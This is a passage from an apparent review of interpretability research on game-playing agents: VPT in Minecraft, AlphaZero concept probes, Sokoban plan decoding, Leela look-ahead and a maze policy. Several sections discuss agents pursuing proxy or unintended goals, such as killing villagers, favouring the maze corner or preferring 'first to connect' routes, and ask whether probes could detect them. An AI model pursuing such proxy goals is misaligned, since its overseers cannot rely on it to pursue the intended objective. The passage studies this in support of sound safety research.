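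In their last experiment, they made a steering vector by subtracting the activations for an empty field from those for a tree, and multiplied it by 3. Adding the vector made VPT keep punching the air even with no trees around, and subtracting it stopped VPT from punching a tree right in front of it. The vector evidently affects attacking, but adding it also made the agent lose some abilities. They do not report subtracting it in front of the villager-tree. If subtracting it stopped VPT from attacking villagers and trees but not zombies, that would suggest the network was processing the villager as a tree.

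To test this more directly, researchers could train a linear probe to distinguish tree trunks from villagers in the open, then apply it to the villager the agent attacked. If the probe classified that villager as a trunk, that would support a perceptual error. If it classified the villager correctly and the agent attacked anyway, the network would have the right information but the policy would not be acting on it, which would point to a proxy goal. Until someone runs this test, a perceptual error is the better explanation, mainly because the agent went on to chop the real logs.

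### One agent and 140 descendants

Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to a biology lab with a single rat, though they did briefly try STEVE-1, a version of VPT that follows written instructions. When they told it to chop trees, it ran to a village house and spent several minutes destroying the building. This is a less clear-cut mistake, since village houses often contain real logs.

*MultiSTEVE-1s* studies the problem using 140 versions of VPT, all fine-tuned to follow instructions with the same settings but controlled differences in training randomness. Some training runs differed only in the last binary digit of one starting weight. The agents they produced varied in behavior almost as much as agents whose starting weights and training data had both varied at random.

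The agents were about equally good at ordinary tasks, but in one setting, one killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. The villager killing therefore wasn't unique to the agent that Jucys and colleagues studied. But this finding isn't an independent replication, because all 140 agents inherited VPT's weights.

Several attention heads that researchers had already described in VPT kept their roles after fine-tuning. If this was true in both the most and the least violent agents, knowing what these heads do would not help identify the dangerous agents. The agents varied much more in how strongly they attended to the same important frame, which might be a better clue. With a collection of this size, researchers could test whether such a measurement predicts how often an agent will kill villagers.

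## AlphaZero: probing for human chess concepts

A linear probe could help settle whether VPT mistook the villager for a tree, but only if a good score is reliable evidence that the network represents the concept being probed. Chess is a good test case because players have spent centuries naming what matters in a position, and programmers have turned many of those ideas into formulas. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used just over 200 such formulas to probe AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. In 2022 they published a revised version under the same title, with results from more training runs.

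"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" investigates whether a network that had never seen a human game would still contain ideas that human players recognise, not whether it had learned unintended strategies.

### The network without its search

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result (the value function). The search plays out possible continuations, uses the network to assess the resulting positions, and chooses a move. The full program plays better than any human. McGrath and colleagues examined the network alone, so the move probabilities they studied are first guesses that the search might have revised.

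The network receives the board as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, one for each kind of piece on each side, plus a few for details such as the right to castle. The stack covers the current position and the seven before it. Twenty layers process the stack in turn, and each outputs 256 channels of 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. The network then splits into a policy branch and a value branch.

AlphaZero starts training from random weights. It plays against itself, running 800 search simulations before each move, and its network learns to predict both the probabilities the search gives to the moves and the result of the game. McGrath and colleagues trained it for a million steps and saved copies along the way, so they could probe the network as its play improved from beginner to expert level.

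### Concepts as formulas

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. One of the simplest gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others can take many values. "Mobility", for example, compares how freely each side's pieces can move. The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose hand-written evaluation adds up scores for material, king safety, threats and so on. They wrote another 116, including one for whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen.

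They drew positions from 100,000 human games and worked out the value of every concept in each position, along with the network's activations. They then trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and stage of training. If $z_n$ is the list of activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the concept's value there, the probe predicts $w \cdot z_n + b$, with the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ chosen to minimise

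$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i| + \lambda |b|$$

The first term is the average squared error over the $N$ training positions (up to 100,000). The other terms penalise large weights. With $\lambda = 0.01$, giving an activation a weight of 0.5 adds 0.005 to the total, which is worthwhile only if it reduces the average error by more than that. Most weights end up at zero, which is why McGrath and colleagues call the probe sparse. Without the penalty, a probe with 16,384 activations as inputs could fit coincidences in its training positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also maps its prediction to a value between 0 and 1.

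The researchers scored each probe on 30,000 positions that it had not seen in training. For concepts with many values, the score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2}$$

where $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the concept's average value. Suppose a concept has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in four test positions, and the probe predicts 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5. Guessing the average, 1.5, every time would give squared errors adding up to 5, so $r^2$ is 1 − 0.5/5, or 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The score for yes-or-no concepts works similarly: guessing gives 0, and 90% correct answers give 0.8.

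### Three baselines

A high score alone would not show that the network had computed anything, because all the information was in the position to begin with. The network can only rearrange it into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared their scores with three baselines:

- probes trained on the raw input, which show what is readable before the network has done any work;
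- probes trained on a network with random weights, which show how much comes merely from spreading the position over thousands of extra numbers;
- probes trained to predict random numbers, which show whether the method finds patterns where there are none.

The probes for random numbers scored zero at every layer and every stage of training. For many real concepts, probes scored low on the raw input and the untrained network, so the later high scores must reflect something the network learned.

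### When and where concepts appeared

Stockfish's total score estimates which side is better and by how much. After 64,000 steps of training, a probe could predict this score from AlphaZero's tenth layer with an $r^2$ above 0.75, as it could for later copies of the network. The probe's $r^2$ was very low at first, began to climb after about 16,000 steps and levelled off at around 128,000. Probes began to pick up many other concepts at around 32,000 steps. The network's opening moves changed over roughly the same period, from a nearly even spread over all twenty legal first moves to a strong preference for popular ones.

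The concepts also differed in where the trained network made them readable.

| Concept | Readability across the layers |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Highest at about layer 10 |
| Whether a queen can be captured | Rises over the early layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Rises through the whole network |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Peaks early, then drops sharply |
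| Number of pawns on the same colour as a lone bishop | Low even at its peak |

Some of the gradual rises follow from the network's construction. Each convolution combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop at one end of a long diagonal takes several layers to reach the other end. Probes can therefore detect a threat to a queen from a nearby piece at earlier layers than a threat from a distant one.

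The mate threat is more interesting because it concerns a move that the opponent has not yet made. In 2021, McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. In the 2022 version, they wrote more cautiously that the network "arguably" encodes some one-step planning. The caution is justified because a network could learn to recognise typical mating patterns without working through the moves.

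When a concept fades in the later layers, the network may have used the information and discarded it, or it may have stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Probing only the last layer would therefore miss concepts that the network represents clearly in its middle layers. McGrath and colleagues found that most scores stop rising after about the tenth layer. They infer that the later layers either choose the move or compute features outside the list of concepts they probed. The probes therefore give the least information about the half of the network closest to the decision, which someone looking for an unintended strategy would most want to examine.

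A low score does not prove that a concept is absent. A probe could easily read the number of pieces each side had from the raw input, but it could read the difference between the two sides' material only after the network had been trained. A weighted sum of the input could compute this difference exactly. The penalty on weights probably kept the probe from doing so, because the difference depends on the pieces of both sides. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the same penalty lowered the scores of many concepts involving pawns, because there are more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

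### Twelve positions with a queen to take

McGrath and colleagues also examined the worst errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. They picked out the worst 0.05% of its predictions, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens.

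The researchers attribute this to a difference in how the two programs search. Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange is over, so its evaluation formula doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture. The probe was trained to imitate Stockfish's formula, but it seems to have picked up the network's more favourable evaluation of these positions.

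This was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage that the researchers examined in this way, so they did not search through many probes to find one whose errors had a neat explanation. A queen is open to capture in only a small share of ordinary positions, so finding this in all 12 positions is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the researchers came up with the explanation after seeing the positions. They could test it by moving the queen out of reach in each position and checking whether the probe's error disappears.

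These errors may be more useful than the high scores for finding unintended strategies. They show where the network's activations depart from a human-written formula, and a person can examine them without knowing in advance what the departures have in common.

### Predicting the value function from concepts

Even if a probe can read a concept, the network's outputs may not depend on it. McGrath and colleagues approached this question from the other end, by trying to predict the network's value from the concepts themselves:

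$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

Here $c$ is a list of concept values, computed from the position by formula, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The weights were fitted to 100,000 positions by minimising the average size of the error. If the only concepts were the differences in the number of each kind of piece, and the fit gave a pawn a weight of 0.2 and a knight a weight of 0.6, an extra pawn in an otherwise level game would predict a value of about 0.20 and an extra knight about 0.54. The ratio of the weights would make a knight worth three pawns, as most chess books teach. In the real fit, the ratios settled close to conventional values after 128,000 steps.

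The researchers repeated this with six of Stockfish's broader concepts. In the 2022 version, which averages over three training runs, material and space (the safe squares a side controls in the centre) were the first to have weights distinguishable from zero, after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially from step 32,000 onward. Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which rewards certain combinations of pieces, received almost no weight. This fits the earlier probing results, where probes could predict imbalance from the early layers but not from the last one.

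Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the authors, reached similar conclusions by studying 100 games between each pair of successive copies before he saw the other results. He judged that the copy from 16,000 steps valued the pieces only crudely, and that later copies differed mainly in how well they handled king safety. The probes located these developments in particular layers but did not reveal them any earlier than the games did.

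The value regression also does not show how the network computes its value, because it does not use the activations. If material predicts the value well, the network may be adding up the pieces, or it may be computing something else that correlates with material.

### Readable and used

The network's first layer gives an unusually clear example of an activation correlating with information it cannot use. McGrath and colleagues measured how strongly individual activations correlated with each piece on each square. One activation, aligned with the square e4, responded to pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with empty squares in front of them. It also correlated with rooks in the corners, which it cannot detect because at this layer it receives information only from the three-by-three block of squares centered on e4. The correlation arises because the arrangement it responds to mostly occurs in openings,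 when the rooks are still on their starting squares.

A probe trained on this activation could therefore do better than chance at predicting a rook in the corner. Testing it on new positions from the same collection of games would not expose the mistake, because the openings in those games also have rooks in the corners. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their own probes may have found a confounder, something that merely occurs alongside the concept. The same problem arises in the maze where the cheese is always on the dish.

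They also acknowledge that there is no threshold of $r^2$ above which a network counts as representing a concept. An $r^2$ of 0.6 might mean that the network computes a rough version of the concept, that it computes one part of it exactly, or that it weighs the parts differently. For example, Stockfish's score for threats combines facts about which pieces are under attack with its programmers' opinions about how much each attack matters. A network could compute all the facts and still have a low $r^2$ because it weighs the attacks differently.

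Even an $r^2$ of 1 would not show that AlphaZero uses a concept. In the network that added three numbers, the sum was readable but had no effect on the answer. To test whether AlphaZero uses a concept, researchers would have to change the concept and see whether the output changes. McGrath and colleagues explain that this is hard in chess because changing one concept can also change another. Suppose an enemy rook is attacking a queen that stands in front of its own king. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so researchers can't change "the queen can be captured" without also changing "the king is in check".

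The alternative is to edit the activations that the probe reads, though such edits can push the network into a state that no real position produces. McGrath and colleagues did not run this test on AlphaZero, but later researchers used edits to confirm their own probe results in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

Differences between training runs are another reason not to infer a strategy from a list of concepts. The probes gave very similar results on a second training run. But in a comparison of four runs, the networks settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez opening. Two gave a knight move a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favored a pawn move. Experts consider the replies about equally good. The reported probe scores can't be used to determine which reply a given network favors.

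### Concepts that nobody has named

Probes find only what somebody has already defined, as Sharkey and colleagues noted, and this is the most serious limit for someone looking for an unintended strategy. If AlphaZero had relied on a cue that chess players have no word for, the probes for all 209 concepts could have worked perfectly without detecting it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

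To look for concepts they had not specified in advance, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, the method that Hilton and colleagues used to sort the CoinRun network into features. It reduces the 256 channels in each layer to 36 patterns without reference to any chess concept. One pattern in the third layer seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. The researchers could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers, which may represent unnamed concepts.

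Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, took this further. Their aim was to find chess ideas in AlphaZero that people do not know, and to teach them to people. Unlike McGrath and colleagues, they made use of the search. When AlphaZero chooses a move, its search has compared a preferred continuation with others that it judged worse. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They looked for a vector $v$ that solves

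$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the preferred and the rejected continuation, and $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Minimising this sum favours vectors that involve few activations. The researchers reversed the inequality for concepts that the preferred continuation avoids. As printed, the problem can be solved trivially by setting every entry in $v$ to zero, so a working version must require the left side to exceed the right by some margin.

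Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 4, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 5, 2) and then (1, 6, 1) along the rejected one. The first activation is higher on the preferred line at both steps, while the second is lower at the second step and the third is lower at the first. The vector (1, 0, 0) therefore meets the condition, and the first activation becomes a candidate for what AlphaZero was choosing moves to increase. This method requires no labeled data. To reduce the chance of picking up noise, the researchers also compared the preferred line with inferior lines that branched off from it a few moves later.

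### Novel and teachable

This procedure yields many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. To narrow the search, Schut and colleagues used only positions where AlphaZero and a clearly weaker version of it disagreed about the best move, so that the vectors would represent ideas AlphaZero learned late in training. They also focused on two layers near the output in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did.

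They next checked whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an early copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

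The students who learned from the concept's positions improved more, but they also improved more on random positions. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from studying instructive positions, regardless of the concept.

The last filter tested concepts for novelty. The researchers collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if a combination of directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more closely than the same number of directions from human games did, for every number they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 initial vectors, about 17 would survive both filters.

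Schut and colleagues also tested whether concept vectors influence AlphaZero's moves, which the earlier study had not done. They used vectors for known strategic themes, with 100 puzzles for each theme, and pushed the network's activations in the direction of the relevant vector:

$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

With a suitable $\alpha$, the network solved more of the puzzles on that theme, and the improvement was greatest for the vectors that had best identified their theme in new positions. This is evidence that the network uses these directions. However, $\beta = 0.01$ worked best overall, which at $\alpha = 0.5$ means halving every activation and adding a push only 0.5% as long as the original activations. The halving alone could change the network's moves, and repeating the edit with random vectors of the same length would show how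 much. The experiment also used themes that people had already labelled, so it supports the newly discovered vectors only indirectly.

### Four grandmasters

The final test involved four of the world's strongest players: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of the discovered concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives these results without linking them to individual players.

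| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with those counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it must be at least about 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The improvement could still be statistically significant, but it is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

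It is also unclear what the players learned. The researchers point out that the new puzzles may have been easier, or that the solutions may have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts. If that group had improved just as much, the particular concepts would have made no difference.

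One example shows how hard such a concept is to put into words. In a position where a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, AlphaZero first moved it to g5. This provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreated to e3. The purpose of the detour only becomes clear four moves later in one of the lines AlphaZero calculated, when White sacrifices the queen. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and the sacrifice leaves White better, but it would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

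The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles on it beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. They concede that it may not be clear exactly what the example positions have in common. People can apparently get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without being able to say what the vector represents.

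### Could a wrong objective have shown up?

AlphaZero's reward is the result of the game, which is what its designers wanted it to optimize, but it could still have learned a proxy, such as capturing material for its own sake. A network that did this would usually win, because the side with more material usually does. Self-play would correct much of this tendency, since greedy captures sometimes lose games, but the tendency could survive in kinds of positions that self-play rarely reaches.

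The training procedure leaves some room for such errors. In 80% of the training games, a side resigned as soon as the network estimated that side's expected score at 5% or less. If the network wrongly evaluated a type of position as lost, many games that reached it would have gone into the training data as losses. AlphaZero played the other 20% of games to the end, which would gradually correct the mistake if such positions came up often enough.

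The methods of McGrath and colleagues would probably not have distinguished the greedy network from one that plays to win. Both networks need to compute material, so a probe could detect it in either. The value regression would also give material a large weight in both, because it uses positions from human games, where more material generally means a better chance of winning. The networks would differ in positions where taking a piece gives up a win, but these would affect the weights only if they made up a noticeable share of the data. The twelve queen positions suggest that the regression's largest errors would be a better place to look. In chess, anyone who suspects greed can also set up a position where taking a piece gives up a win and see whether the network takes it.

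The method of Schut and colleagues has a better chance in principle of finding proxy goals. It looks for whatever AlphaZero's preferred lines contain more of, which could include a proxy goal nobody had thought of. But the researchers assumed that every plan serves the best possible result, so they interpreted each vector as a means of winning. Their filters would also have discarded many proxies. Both versions of AlphaZero would share a greedy habit learned early, so they would often agree on the greedy move and the position would be left out. Human players are greedy too, so the novelty filter might have removed the habit even if it had passed the first filter. Someone looking for proxy goals would have to drop both filters and find another way to sort through the thousands of remaining vectors.

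Schut and colleagues noticed one habit that a human player might not want. When AlphaZero is winning, it sometimes chooses a slow route to victory where a grandmaster would simplify the position and finish the game. They found this habit by comparing AlphaZero's moves with the grandmasters' choices, and they attribute it to the training objective, which has no penalty for taking longer. They didn't use the concept vectors for either step.

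## The Sokoban agent: reading a plan before it is carried out

The AlphaZero probes mostly tested for facts about the current position. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested for what an agent was going to do later in the game, which would be more useful as a warning. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a single push can make a level unsolvable long before it ends.

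### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player pushes a box by walking into it but can't pull one, so a box in a corner stays there. Even pushing a box onto a target can make the puzzle unsolvable if the target is at the entrance to a corridor and another box is at the far end, because the player can no longer reach that box.

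The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is "model-free", meaning it cannot query a simulator of the game and has no component built to predict the next board. It learns from reward alone. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a DRC that earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

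Bush and colleagues' network has three layers with memory. Each layer has 32 channels laid out like the 8-by-8 board, so each square has 32 numbers in every layer. The network passes through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

DRC agents behave as if they plan. Taufeeque and colleagues cite a 4.7% improvement in the share of levels solved when the network receives the first screen ten times before it has to move. But extra computation might also help an agent that relies on rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them.

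### Two questions about every square

They guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, and defined two concepts:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could determine the correct value only after an episode ended, by looking at what the agent had done. They therefore did not need to define a good plan, and the same method would work on an agent with bad plans.

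The probes were weighted sums like those used on AlphaZero, with one sum for each value. The smallest used only the 32 numbers at the square in question. Accuracy would have been misleading, because about nine squares in ten will never have a box leave them again, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score instead. For the value "left", F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the probe's "left" predictions that are correct and the share of true "left" squares that it identifies. If 120 squares are "left" and the probe predicts "left" 100 times, 90 of them correctly, the two shares are 0.9 and 0.75, and F1 is 0.82.

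The table gives F1, averaged over the five values, for probes on the network's second layer. For comparison, it includes probes that received the raw board instead of the network's activations.

| What the probe predicts | Network, one square | Raw board, one square | Network, 3-by-3 patch | Raw board, 3-by-3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's next arrival | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| The next push of a box | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

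The one-square comparison favors the network, because its numbers at a square already include information from the surrounding squares, while the raw board shows only whether the square holds a wall, a box or something else. But even with a 3-by-3 patch, predictions from the raw board are much worse than those from the network. A larger patch hardly improves the network's predictions, so the network seems to store most of the plan for a square at that square.

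### Watching the plan change

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows. The arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets, often with a few mistakes. Over successive ticks, paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first showed a box taking a short route that would have blocked a corridor. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route that left the corridor open.

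These are selected examples, mostly from levels the researchers designed by hand. The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The F1 score rose during the wait, so the decoded plan was getting closer to what the agent would eventually do. This alone does not show that the plan was improving, since the score would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan.

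A set of corridor levels provides better evidence. The agent starts next to a box, which is next to a target at the corridor's entrance. Pushing the box straight onto that target earns an immediate reward but makes the level unsolvable, because a second box and target are at the far end. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long and three steps of waiting when it was 14 squares long. This is what one would expect if a search had to work back along the corridor.

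In five example levels with the longest corridor, the plan decoded after the first three ticks included the fatal push. As the agent waited, arrows spread backward from the far end. Once they reached the entrance, the plan changed, and the agent moved the first box out of the way. It solved all five levels when it waited five steps first, and none when it didn't wait.

Here inspection revealed a mistake early enough for someone to stop the push. However, the researchers had designed these levels to cause that mistake, and they did not count how often the decoded plan correctly predicted it across all the corridor levels. The mistake was also one of competence, because the agent had not searched far enough and found the right solution when given more time.

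### Making the agent follow a different plan

To test whether the agent used the plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. A probe's weights for a value such as "left" form a list of 32 numbers, $w_{\text{left}}$, which they added to the network's memory $g$ at one square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_{\text{left}}$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" at the squares of the short route and the vector for a direction at the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar length.

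| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied a lot between random vectors, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's route. The probe vectors' advantage is therefore least certain for boxes in the first layer, where it is smallest.

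The researchers also edited the agent's plan in 200 levels that were similar to the corridor levels and that the agent could not solve without waiting. In one version, they changed only the entrance square, adding the direction in which the agent would step into the corridor. The edit did not specify what to do with the box, but when they made it in the second layer, the agent often moved the box aside and solved the level. This suggests that the network adjusted the rest of its plan to fit the edit. Editing the box's square in that layer worked no better than using random vectors, so the layers probably do different things.

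### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues read the plan without probes in a separately trained DRC. They inspected all 96 of its channels by hand and classified 59 as path channels. A typical one is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover later steps, so the network can store two pushes in different directions from the same square.

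The researchers tested these labels by erasing the state each channel carried over from the previous step. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased the state of a random 37 of the path channels, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different action than it was about to take. This worked 86.3% of the time with the channels for box movements and 53.2% with the channels for the agent's own movements, which matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. Edits based on probes worked 82.5% of the time for box movements and 20.7% for the agent's movements. They conclude that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence for this is strong for the agent's movements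 but weak for the boxes, where the gap is within the margins of error.

Because single channels hold the plan, the researchers could see how the network builds it by examining the kernels, the small filters that connect one channel to another. Some kernels start a path at a box or a target. Others copy activity to the next square, either straight ahead or, more weakly, around a corner. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels pass back along a dead-end path until it disappears. When two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other, and only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

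Suppose a kernel passes on 80% of a square's value at each step. A value of 1 at the start of a path falls to 0.8, then 0.64, and is below 0.04 after 15 squares. Plans in the real network faded similarly on boards much larger than the 10-by-10 ones used in training. In one family of zigzag levels, the agent failed on every board larger than 15 by 15. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the memory by 1.2, the agent solved boards up to 25 by 25. In the example, the same change would raise 80% to 96% and leave more than half the original value after 15 squares.

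The team found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They concede that their account is incomplete. It does not explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes makes it choose a different plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

A network can also look ahead within a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, without its search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. They used activation patching to replace the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply was unusually important.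 Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. A probe predicted that later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

These results apply to difficult positions that the network gets right, and Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that this depends heavily on the position.

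### What selects among the plans

A decoded plan shows what an agent is about to do, but it may not reveal the agent's goal, because many goals can lead to the same plan. When the cheese always lies on the dish, for example, the mouse goes to the same place whether its goal is the cheese or the dish. The goal determines which plan the agent prefers, including in situations it has not yet met.

Reading the plan could still help when the two objects are in different places. The planned route would show the mouse heading for the dish before it got there, much as the arrows showed the fatal push in Sokoban. But someone would first have to put the mouse in such a maze, and a probe trained in ordinary mazes would have to remain accurate there.

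Even a correctly decoded plan may not be the one the agent follows. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations of Leela's middle layers directly into its output stage to see which move each layer would produce. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the correct move but the final output did not. In these puzzles, the signs of look-ahead were still present and a probe could predict the later move with up to 79% accuracy, but Leela did not follow the plan.

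Most of the correct moves started a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they steered the second-to-last layer to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a broader set, with the same edit, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved. The edit may therefore have made Leela's play bolder in general, as well as removing whatever was overriding the plan.

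The training objective did not cause the mistakes, because the search that generates Leela's training targets strongly favoured the correct moves. A preference for safety that usually works but sometimes loses a winning position resembles a proxy. But the researchers found this preference by starting from puzzles that Leela had already got wrong, so they explained known mistakes rather than predicting them.

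Taufeeque and colleagues came closer to predicting a mismatch from a network's internals. Their agent's reward favours short solutions by deducting 0.1 points for every step. But the strength of a path in the network does not reflect its length. Short routes usually win because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers predicted that a longer route would win if it had a head start. They wrote two routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, leaving two squares out of each. The agent chose the longer one. When they left three squares out of the longer route, the agent chose the shorter one.

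The agent thus uses "first to connect" as a proxy for "shortest", and the researchers confirmed this by correctly predicting its behaviour. They had to write the partial plans into the network themselves, so the test doesn't show that the agent would make this mistake in an ordinary level. Since straight extensions are stronger than turns, a level where the longer route has few turns and the shorter one has many might test whether it would.

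Taufeeque and colleagues cite this mismatch and the planning process in calling the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. But the mismatch concerns which route a box takes, and both routes end at a target. None of these studies of Sokoban or Leela set out to examine an agent with a wrong goal. Taufeeque and colleagues hope later work will identify a network's goal directly.

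The network builds its plans backward from the squares it treats as destinations, and the kernels that start these paths respond to the colour of the targets. Suppose that every target in training had been in a corner, and an agent had learned to push boxes into corners. Its decoded plans would look correct in every training level, but the kernels that start its backward paths might respond to walls instead of targets. Researchers could check for this by examining those kernels, without having to test the agent on levels with the targets moved.

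## The maze agent: cheese channels and steering vectors

Taufeeque and colleagues hoped that later work would identify a network's goal directly. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had already attempted this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a maze-solving agent from Langosco and colleagues. The agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, but it sometimes went to the top-right corner of the maze instead. Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese, and they could partly steer the agent by editing them. They learned much less about the agent's unintended attraction to the corner.

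### Cheese in one corner

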